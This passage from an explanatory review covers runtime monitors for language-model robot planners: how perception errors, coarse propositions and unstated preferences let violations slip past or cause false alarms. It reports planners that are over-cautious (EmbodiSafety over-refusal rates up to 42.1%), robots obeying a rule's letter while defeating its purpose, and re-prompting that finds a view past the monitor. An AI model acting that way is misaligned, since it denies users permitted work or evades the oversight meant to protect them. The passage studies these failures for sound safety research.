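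Review should still remove many errors. If 5% of formulas are wrong and a reviewer overlooks 15% of those, fewer than 1% of the formulas remain wrong, and a set of ten is entirely right about 93% of the time. This calculation assumes that reviewers overlook errors at random. That assumption may not hold in the case of the pie and the fish, because a reviewer who mistakes U for W will think the wrong formula matches the user's sentence and approve it.

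## When the monitor misreads the world

Even with a correct formula, the monitor depends on true-or-false values from other software. If those values are wrong, it may miss a violation or block an action the user would have allowed.

### From a sensor reading to a truth value

To determine whether "the robot is in the bedroom" is true, a laser scanner measures the distances to the walls, localisation software estimates the robot's position from them, and a map assigns that position to a room. Suppose the household has moved a partition and nobody has updated the map, so a strip of the bedroom is still labelled as hallway. If the robot must stay out of the bedroom, it can drive into the strip without the monitor detecting the violation, because `in_bedroom` remains false. If the robot may enter the bedroom but a rule limits how often it can enter the hallway, each move from the bed to the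 strip counts as a hallway entry, which can cause a false alarm.

To evaluate `holds_phone`, a detector has to label the objects in an image, and a second test has to check whether the phone is in the gripper. If the detector misses the phone or labels it as a wallet, the proposition stays false. If the detector labels a calculator as a phone, the monitor stops the robot from picking up the calculator.

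In RoboGuard, a language model writes the formulas from the robot's map, so a missed object can mean that a rule is never written. Ravichandran and colleagues told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to enforce and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a formula against the collision. If the software had never recognised the person, RoboGuard would not have written that formula.

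In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a proposition such as "the gripper is holding the object" needs its own classifier, detector or handcrafted test, which may be brittle or badly calibrated. Their alternative compares the camera image with reference images. A pretrained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the proposition counts as true if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of a reference image.

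One of their examples has the same form as the phone rule: the gripper must never grasp an object. Over four frames, the distance from the "not grasped" references was 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With a threshold of 0.409, the monitor correctly reported a violation in the fourth frame, where the gripper had grasped the object. The logic is exact, but the verdict depends on a small difference between measured distances. A threshold of 0.43 would have missed the violation in that frame, and one of 0.40 would have raised the alarm a frame earlier.

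### How a brief error lasts

A monitor's memory of earlier steps makes it useful across plan revisions, but it also means that a momentary misreading can affect the rest of the errand. If `coffee_on` is wrongly true for one step, the monitor marks the coffee rule as permanently satisfied. The same error in `holds_phone` makes it mark the phone rule as permanently violated. If `in_hall` briefly turns false while the robot is standing in the hallway, the monitor counts another entry when it turns true again.

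Even if a detector falsely reports a held phone in only one of every 10,000 frames, at ten frames a second it causes a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Requiring the phone to appear in five consecutive frames would remove most isolated errors but delay a genuine detection by about half a second. It wouldn't help if the detector mistook a calculator for a phone in every frame.

Errors can also arise between the robot and the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* notes that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones can cause false readings that engineers must tune their monitors to handle. It defines four faults, in which a state in the trace repeats, disappears, changes places with its neighbour or turns into a different state. Applied to the book errand, these definitions give the following possible errors:

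| Fault in the trace | Phone rule | Coffee rule | Television rule | Hallway rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state repeats | None | None | None | None |
| A state disappears | Missed violation | Either error | Either error | Missed violation |
| Two neighbouring states change places | None | Either error | Either error | Either error |
| A state turns into another | Either error | Either error | Either error | Either error |

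"Either error" means the fault can hide a violation or cause a false alarm, depending on the trace. Repetition is harmless because none of the four formulas refers to the next step, but it could change the verdict on a rule containing "immediately after". A misread proposition belongs in the bottom row because it turns one state into another, which can affect any of the rules.

### Actions that don't go as predicted

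A monitor that checks actions in advance can be wrong even if every sensor is right. Suppose a user limits the robot to three hallway entries, and it has used all three. It can reach the bookshelf from the kitchen through either the living room or the hallway. The planner proposes "walk to the bookshelf", and the monitor allows it because its model predicts the living-room route. But somebody has closed the living-room door, so the navigation software sends the robot through the hallway a fourth time.

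The monitor detects the fourth entry when the robot crosses the threshold, too late to prevent it. But its record of the errand is still correct, so it can check the next revision against that record. After a perception error, the record itself may be wrong. The remedies also differ, because telling the navigation software that the hallway was closed to the robot would have prevented the detour, while a better camera would not have.

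### Propositions that leave out what matters

If a user asks the robot to keep a bowl of soup level, the monitor needs a proposition about the bowl's tilt. If it has only `holds_bowl`, it can't detect that the soup is spilling, even with perfect sensors and predictions.

SafeTap, the shield for a walking robot, uses a deliberately coarse encoding of its surroundings. Rodríguez and Sánchez encode the terrain as flat, rocky, slippery or soft, and the distance to the nearest obstacle as a level from 0 to 15. If the sixteen levels covered four metres, each would span 25 centimetres, so a rule to stay 60 centimetres away would have to become 50 or 75. The encoding also doesn't record what the obstacle is, so it can't distinguish "slow down near children" from "slow down near furniture".

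A trace can also be too coarse in time. Suppose the robot may not enter the bedroom, but its route from the kitchen to the bookshelf crosses a corner of that room. If the monitor evaluates `in_bedroom` only before and after the walk, the proposition is false both times and the trace doesn't record the violation. The checks that Yang and colleagues make during each action would catch the crossing if they were frequent enough. At one metre per second, a robot crosses 60 centimetres of bedroom in 0.6 seconds. Assuming the crossings start at random moments, a monitor that checks once a second misses 40% of them, and one that checks five times a second catches them all.

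RoboGuard's propositions raise a similar problem. In Ravichandran and colleagues' simplified example, the propositions are `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`, which record where a plan sends the robot but not what it passes on the way. A formula that forbids `goto(bedroom)` would accept a trip through the bedroom to the bookshelf unless the plan listed the bedroom as a stop.

### What "guaranteed" means in each system

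Let *w* be the trace of what really happens and *m*(*w*) the trace that the monitor receives. The theorems behind these systems establish that *m*(*w*) satisfies the formula. The user wants *w* to satisfy it. The developers bridge the gap with assumptions, which they state openly:

| System | Assumption | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | Perfect truth values and a perfect model of how actions change them | The monitor can detect any violation of the formulas before it happens |
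| RoboGuard | An accurate world model | The outcome complies with the formulas written from that model |
| SafeTap | Surroundings that the 20-bit encoding describes and that stay within the model's limits | The commands satisfy the formula for every permitted sequence of encoded readings |

Safety Chip's perfect safety scores in simulation depended on the simulator to supply the truth values of propositions. Yang and colleagues plan to use neural networks to judge truth values and to let users introduce new propositions freely. Both changes would make the system more practical, but would also give up the assumption that the truth values are correct.

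Ravichandran and colleagues list RoboGuard's need for an accurate world model first among its limitations. Their theorem would still hold if the model were severely compromised, but they write that safety failures would result.

SafeTap's guarantee covers the worst behaviour of the surroundings, but only as the encoding represents them. If the terrain sensor reports "flat" on ice, the shield doesn't apply the speed limit for slippery ground, and the encoded trace contains no violation. A faulty sensor can also break the model's assumption that the slope changes by at most two units per step. A reading that jumps from 3 to 12 and back falls outside the guarantee, even on a smooth hill. Rodríguez and Sánchez generated only slopes that respected this limit, so they didn't test how the shield handles such a reading. They leave combining perception uncertainty with formal guarantees to future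 work.

### Reporting "unknown"

When a reading is doubtful, a monitor can keep every automaton state that fits the readings so far instead of treating the reading as true or false. If those states lead to different verdicts, it can report "unknown". This means that the monitor can't establish what has already happened, whereas "undecided" means that the future could still change the outcome.

In the coffee rule example, the robot presses the switch, but a cupboard door hides the machine's light, so the monitor keeps two possibilities, "still waiting for the machine" and "satisfied". If the planner then proposes taking the book, this leads to a violation in the first case but not the second. The system can block the action and have the robot look at the machine first. If the light is on, only "satisfied" remains and the robot may take the book. The number of possibilities is bounded because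 the automaton for the whole book errand has only 29 states.

Bollig presents runtime verification in general from this perspective of partial information. Tracking several possibilities is also safer than replacing every uncertain value with a fixed cautious one, because the cautious value depends on the rule. The monitor should assume that an unconfirmed visit to the television didn't happen if the robot must go there after shelving the book, but that it did happen if the robot must never go near the television. If a user has both kinds of rule, the monitor would need opposite values for the same proposition.

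A monitor that allows for everything that may have happened may stop the robot more often. If it can't determine whether the robot has entered the hallway twice or three times, it has to block the next entry. In some situations, no action will be safe under every possibility, and the robot then needs a way to gather more information or call someone.

### Calibrating the uncertainty

A monitor that reports "unknown" needs a rule for when a reading is doubtful. Conformal prediction, the method behind ConformalNL2LTL, can supply one. For a detector that labels objects, it works like this:

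1. Collect *M* labelled images and choose an acceptable error rate α.
2. Score each image as one minus the detector's confidence in the correct label, so that a high score marks a bad reading.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*M* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new image, keep every label in which the detector's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.

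The resulting set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the detector gives the object in the gripper confidences of 0.55 for "phone", 0.35 for "wallet" and 0.10 for "remote control". The set then contains "phone" and "wallet", so `holds_phone` is unknown.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to shields. Its perception component returns a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is allowed in all of them. The case study is an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem with a model in which the agent can't observe its state directly. Kapoor and colleagues also use conformal prediction, to set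 the distance thresholds for their embeddings, and report strong agreement with the true state in several manipulation environments.

The 2025 shield's guarantee under imperfect perception applies to each step separately, so errors can accumulate over an errand. If each set has a 99% chance of containing the true state and the errors are independent, all the sets in a hundred-step errand are right only about 37% of the time, though a wrong set doesn't always lead to a violation. Keeping the chance of any wrong set below 5% over those hundred steps, without assuming independence, would require 99.95% at each step and at least 1,999 calibration examples.

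As with ConformalNL2LTL, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration examples, so a threshold calibrated on photographs from a bright laboratory may not be valid in a dim flat.

### HERACLEs

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents HERACLEs, a planner, not a monitor, that calibrates whole plans instead of single steps. Its propositions are subtasks in ordinary language, such as "deliver a bottle of water to the kitchen table", and an LTL formula specifies their order. A symbolic planner chooses the next subtask, and a language model then selects the robot's actions from a list, one at a time.

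At each step, HERACLEs uses conformal prediction to turn the language model's scores into a set of plausible actions. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, HERACLEs looks for another subtask that would advance the mission, and if there is none, it asks the user. In one demonstration, the robot had to bring "a drink" and the set included both water and Coke, so the robot asked which to bring.

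To calibrate, Wang and colleagues score each example mission by the step where the language model had the least confidence in the correct action. Using that worst step lets the guarantee cover the whole plan. If a user accepts an error rate of α, the robot completes at least 1 − α of new missions on average. The theorem assumes that the robot performs every action without error, users always give the right answer, the missions are feasible, and the new missions come from the same distribution as the examples. HERACLEs also starts with the correct label and location of every object.

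The researchers tested the planner on 111 simulated missions, with 20 calibration missions for each, and repeated the process 100 times. They compared it with KnowNo, an earlier planner that also uses conformal prediction but receives the whole mission in English.

| Target success (%) | Language model | HERACLEs: success (%) | HERACLEs: help rate (%) | KnowNo: help rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
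| 90 | Llama 2-13b | 93.3 | 9 | 81 |
| 90 | Llama 3-8b | 91.0 | 20 | 67 |
| 95 | Llama 2-13b | 97.2 | 12 | 87 |
| 95 | Llama 3-8b | 98.1 | 24 | 71 |

Without help from users, HERACLEs succeeded in 81.26% of missions with Llama 2-13b and 89.7% with Llama 3-8b. It therefore needed some help to reach its targets, but much less than KnowNo did. The journal version of *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* adds hardware experiments.

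Wang and colleagues described the same four deliveries with four propositions, then three, two and one. As the number of propositions fell, the help rate rose from 10% to 35%, 50% and then 85%, because each broader proposition left more of the planning to the language model.

HERACLEs applies conformal prediction to the language model's choice of action and takes the objects' labels and locations as given. These results therefore don't show that conformal prediction can correct a monitor's perception. HERACLEs's formulas also exclude "always", so they can't express any of the four rules in the book errand as written.

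Scoring a whole sequence by its worst step could still be useful for monitors. Researchers could record complete errands, score each by its worst perception error and calibrate on those scores. Twenty recorded errands would support a guarantee of at most 20/21, or about 95%.

Re-prompting would make even that guarantee hard to keep. Suppose the planner keeps proposing new ways to move the phone, and each new camera angle has an independent 1% chance of making the detector mislabel the phone. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is about 10%. The robot acts on the first view in which the monitor allows the action, so the views it acts on are no longer a representative sample of ordinary views. Calibration would therefore have to include errands in which the planner revises its plan after rejections.

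## Preferences the user never stated

Even with correct formulas and perfect sensors, a robot can follow all of its user's rules and still do something the user would have forbidden. The monitor's verdict on the book errand depends on six propositions. If these have the same values at every step of two traces, the monitor gives both traces the same verdict, even if the robot carried the book through a puddle in one of them.

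### Why users leave preferences out

Some preferences are too obvious to state. Someone who asks a robot to put a book on a shelf doesn't add that it mustn't tear off the cover to make the book fit.

Users discover other preferences only when they see a plan. Someone who asks the robot to put the groceries away may not think about shelf heights until she sees that the plan puts the coffee jar out of her reach.

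Preferences about degree are hard to state because a formula needs a cut-off. A user who wants quiet while the baby sleeps might accept a vacuum cleaner two rooms away but not one outside the nursery door, and probably couldn't name a limit in decibels.

Users also leave out exceptions they would grant if asked. Someone who told the robot never to pick up the phone would still want it to lift the phone out of a puddle. A monitor that enforces G ¬`holds_phone` is too strict here because it blocks that action.

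### Obeying a rule and defeating its purpose

A user can also state a rule without stating its purpose. "If you open the fridge, close it later" becomes G(`opens_fridge` → F `closes_fridge`). A robot that opens the fridge at nine and closes it at noon satisfies this formula, although the milk is warm by then. Re-prompting can even encourage the delay, because the monitor detects no violation until the planner declares the errand finished, and the easiest correction at that point is to add "close the fridge" as the last step.

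A two-minute deadline would help, but the robot could close the door just in time and immediately reopen it. The user wants the food to stay cold, so a limit on the fridge's temperature would match the purpose better, if the robot can read that temperature.

Safety tests can have the same gap. In IS-Bench, the household benchmark by Lu and colleagues, 75.8% of the 388 hazards require the robot to follow a risky action with a corrective one, such as turning off the stove after cooking. The test checks that a later action does this. *EMBGuard* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes some of its safety goals as conditions that only the final state has to meet. A plan that turned off the stove only at the last step would meet such a condition. The benchmark's reference plans have at most 15 steps, which limits the delay, but a household task can last all afternoon.

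A robot can satisfy a conditional rule by never triggering its condition, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For example, a robot that never points its camera at the floor obeys the rule "if you see a spill, wipe it up", or G(`sees_spill` → F `spill_wiped`). A program can detect vacuous satisfaction afterwards by checking whether `sees_spill` was ever true, but the check does not show whether the robot failed to look or the floor was clean.

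### What a revision can lose without changing a verdict

Suppose the planner's first plan puts a cup under the coffee machine, switches the machine on and then fetches the book. The user never mentioned a cup. When the robot fails to grasp the cup, the revised plan drops that step and starts by switching the machine on, so coffee runs over the counter.

The monitor reports no violation, because `coffee_on` becomes true before `holds_book` under either plan. Keeping the monitor's state across revisions doesn't help, because the state never included the cup. The test for weakened formulas doesn't help either, because the formula hasn't changed. A comparison of the two plans would show the missing cup, but also every harmless change.

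The first plan respected this preference by luck or common sense, and nothing requires the next plan to respect it. Each revision gives the planner another chance to drop such a preference. The simulated users in AdaPlanBench held about twenty undisclosed preferences per task, which suggests how many there could be.

### General rules applied to the home

RoboGuard's method of applying general rules to a map can cover preferences that nearly everyone shares. Lu and colleagues built their benchmark in a similar way. GPT-4o extracted safety principles from household scenes, people narrowed them to 30, and GPT-4o turned those into formal conditions for particular tasks. For example, "Turn the burner off after use" became a condition that applies whenever a plan turns on a stove.

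A monitor could enforce such conditions, but a person or program must first notice that a principle applies. *HomeGuard* (2026) distinguishes openly malicious instructions from contextual risks, which it describes as much harder to identify. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of "cook some food", a request that sounds harmless but that a robot can complete while leaving a fire hazard.

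Early planners did badly even with openly dangerous requests. On *SafeAgentBench* (2024), they rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions, according to the survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The benchmark's developers concluded that a better language model improved planning but barely affected safety awareness. That conclusion looks out of date for the strongest models. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores recent ones under the labels "Harm", "Under" and "Over", which presumably stand for harm done, too little caution and too much. These are its results for whole action sequences:

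| Model | Harm (%) | Under (%) | Over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 7.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.5 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| HomeGuard-8B | 25.3 | 49.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.5 | 75.0 | 10.5 |

The harm scores are consistent with a set of 79 cases, in which 1.3% would be a single case. If the labels mean what they appear to, the best models now rarely cause harm but are often too cautious. An overly cautious model would probably also write rules that forbid harmless actions. Small models, which are easier to run on a robot, still do badly.

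*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested 22 models and found overall risk rates from 9.02% for GPT-5.2 to 69.41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most models did worse on norms for working with people than on the safety of equipment and surroundings. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests models on long household tasks with several hazards at once, and they struggled even under idealised conditions.

Planners may also fail to take precautions. With a general safety reminder, InternVL3-78B met 81.8% of the IS-Bench conditions that applied after a risky action but only 18.3% of those that applied before one. A monitor is well suited to enforcing precautions because it can block the risky action until the required condition holds. But Lu and colleagues found that the main difficulty was noticing the risk, and a model that doesn't notice a risk won't write a formula for the monitor to enforce.

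*SafetyALFRED* (2026) tests separately whether a model recognises a hazard when asked about it and whether it deals with the hazard during a task. A model that can only recognise hazards might still be useful for writing a monitor's rules. However, all these benchmarks concern dangers that almost anyone would want to avoid. They don't test whether a model can work out limits specific to one user, such as being unable to reach the top shelf.

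### Constraints mined from demonstrations

People reveal some preferences in how they act. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learned one constraint from recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control, and another from driving logs. Nobody had labelled the recordings or written down the norms.

The constraints are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which uses measurements such as speed and distance where LTL uses propositions. An STL formula also gives each trace a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "always stay at least 0.48 metres away", robustness is the smallest distance in the trace minus 0.48. A robot that passes three people at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.51 metres scores 0.03, because its closest pass was three centimetres farther away than the rule required. The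 score suits preferences that are matters of degree, although the formula still needs a cut-off.

The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, and a formula that is always true would fit them perfectly. The researchers therefore had to create bad examples:

1. Ten procedures alter each recording so that one or two measurements leave their normal range, for instance by making the robot go faster or crowd the person ahead. A language model adds one more altered version.
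2. The researchers specify only which direction is worse, such as closer or faster, and leave the limits to be learned.
3. A search driven by a language model proposes formulas and favours those with the highest value of

   average robustness on recordings − λ₁ × average of max(0, robustness) on altered versions − λ₂ × complexity.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the search penalises a formula for accepting bad examples and for being complicated. The pavement recordings produced 17 clauses, each beginning with "always". One requires the robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from pedestrians. Another requires 0.6 metres of clearance unless at least three people are nearby, although nobody had stated this exception for crowds.

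The bad examples affected which clauses the search chose, but hardly affected the limits. Varying the size of the alterations sixteenfold moved the limits by a median of 0.6%. The formula detected 45.7% of the hardest type of alteration when the search used bad examples, and none when it didn't.

Nukapotula and colleagues used the formulas as shields for three existing controllers in simulation. Each shield predicts the next few steps and replaces any action that would violate the formula while a person or vehicle is close.

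| Controller | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | 14 | 4 | 32 routes | 30 routes |
| PointNav, indoors | 38.1% of runs | 18.5% of runs | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Simple network, indoors | 30.1% of runs | 5.2% of runs | 32.1% | 32.7% |

Each row of the indoor results covers 1,839 runs, and the changes in success are small enough to be due to chance. The shield therefore prevented many collisions with little loss of success, by enforcing a norm that nobody wrote by hand.

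The pavement formula is less accurate than these results suggest. It rejected 21.7% of the original recordings, all of which show acceptable behaviour. On separate simulator data, it flagged only 51.8% of contacts with people and also flagged 22.3% of the periods without contact. The shield probably did better because it looks ahead, acts only when someone is close, and receives people's exact positions from the simulator.

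EvoPlan also plans whole errands, and it checks every revised plan against the same mined formula, so a norm it has learned still applies after re-planning. In five simulated factory missions among walking pedestrians, the robot collided once, where the crowd was densest, when the system couldn't find a permitted new plan in time. The reported distances also fell below the formula's half-metre limit in two other missions. In tests on a physical robot, a hand-set distance limit, not the mined formula, triggered re-planning.

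The method can learn only norms that its measurements and alterations represent. When the researchers left out every alteration involving crowd density, the formula kept 4% of the detection that those alterations had contributed. Limits that apply at every moment can't require actions to happen in a set order, such as putting the cup in place before switching on the coffee machine. The recordings show how a group of operators tends to steer, which may not be how a particular user wants the robot to behave.

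### What the state of a room reveals

A robot can also learn people's preferences from the state in which they have left a room. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

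Their algorithm describes Alice's preferences by weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. It considers every past that could have led to the present state *s*₀, and chooses the weights that make that state most likely:

θ* = argmax over θ of Σ over possible pasts *p*(past, *s*₀ | θ)

The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred preferences and the user's instruction. In small grid worlds, it avoided the vase and inferred from the two apples already in Alice's basket that she wanted it to collect more. Robots using methods that only penalise change didn't collect them.

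The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it. It avoided the vase when it treated Alice's starting point as unknown. In a flat, a phone that people have stepped around for a week is stronger evidence of care than one on an unused shelf. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes a similar point with an untrodden carpet beside a paved path.

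Shah and colleagues assumed hand-coded features and full knowledge of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with learned models and reproduced a specific skill from a single state, but it did so in a physics simulator, which is much simpler than a furnished home.

Many preferences leave no trace in a room. A room looks the same whether someone vacuumed it during the baby's nap or afterwards. The method also produces weights rather than prohibitions, so a strong enough instruction can outweigh the preference for keeping the vase intact. A monitor could protect the vase only if someone turned the result into a formula such as G ¬`breaks_vase`.

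### Asking the user

Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might tell Alice when her instruction conflicts with her inferred preferences and ask what she wants. The robot then wouldn't have to guess how to weigh one against the other. Showing her the plan could also reveal preferences she hadn't thought about, such as one about the height of the coffee jar.

A plan revision is a good time to ask such questions. The system could list the steps that the new plan drops, then ask, "The robot will no longer put a cup under the machine. Is that all right?" The answer could become a new formula, although the monitor would also need a proposition for the cup.

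Questions don't help if the user doesn't suspect a problem and the system doesn't detect one. If the first plan had also left out the cup, the comparison would show no difference. Users may also tire of answering and start approving everything.

### Ranking rules that may give way

Weighted specifications can handle exceptions by letting a planner break a less important rule to keep a more important one. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, assign each formula a reward and search for the trace with the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies. In their example, a car leaves its lane to pass a parked car but gives higher priority to avoiding collisions. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applied the idea to a golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and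 returned to its lane.

Tůmová and colleagues combine the rules' formulas into one weighted automaton, pair it with a model of the surroundings and search once. With ten rules, trying every subset separately could take 1,024 searches.

For the phone in the puddle, the user might give "keep valuables dry" a reward of 4, "never pick up the phone" 2 and "stay off the rug" 1. The robot would then rescue the phone. Because each reward is double the next, a rule always outweighs all the lower ones combined. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a more general scheme that ranks rules in levels and sets a penalty for breaking each one.

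The rescue works only because someone wrote the rule about valuables. Ranking settles conflicts between stated rules but can't supply a missing one. Under Tůmová and colleagues' definition, a plan also receives either the whole reward for a formula or none of it, so forty trips through the hallway are penalized no more than four.

Ranking also weakens a monitor's protection. If delivering the book ranks above leaving the phone alone, the robot may move the phone by picking it up whenever the phone is in the way, though the user might have preferred the robot to stop and ask. It would be safer to enforce the user's prohibitions strictly and allow only exceptions that the user has confirmed.

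### Can anyone list all the rules?

Huang, Pan and Ye (2025) object in *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* that temporal-logic methods require an exhaustive list of safety conditions, which nobody can write for an open-ended environment. In their example, a robot fetches vegetables while a child approaches a hot stove. No rule covers the child, so the monitor reports no violation.

Their alternative represents people and objects as a graph. A language model rates the danger of each pairing, such as a baby and a kettle, and the system combines this rating with the distance between the two. A trained neural network called a Graphormer then predicts which pairs are hazardous, and the planner revises its plan in response.

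At the chosen setting, the detector found 91.39% of hazardous pairs, and 29.27% of its warnings were correct. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were hazardous, it would find about 91 and raise about 220 false alarms.

In planning tests in simulated kitchens, the detector and the temporal-logic rules both alerted the planner to every hazard. But on the cooking task, the planner dealt with the hazard in 95% of cases with the detector and 40% with the rules. The difference must come from what happened after the warning, perhaps because the detector's warnings were more informative. The comparison doesn't test the objection about missing rules, because Huang and colleagues had written rules for all the hazards in advance.

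The objection still holds, as the coffee cup example shows. Thinking of the rules is difficult, but checking them is fast. Huang and colleagues measured 0.0002 seconds for one rule, so a thousand would take about 0.2 seconds if the time grew in proportion to the number of rules.

However, a learned judgement lacks the formal guarantees of temporal logic, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge are strong. A detector that misses 9% of hazards can't be used to prove that the robot will respond to all of them. EvoPlan keeps part of the guarantee by learning a formula and then enforcing it, but Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to that formula.

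A monitor can also take a single proposition, such as `child_in_danger`, from a learned detector and enforce a fixed rule that the robot must call an adult whenever the proposition is true. This way, nobody has to list every dangerous object. The monitor can guarantee that the robot responds when the detector reports danger, but not that the detector will report it when a child reaches for the stove.
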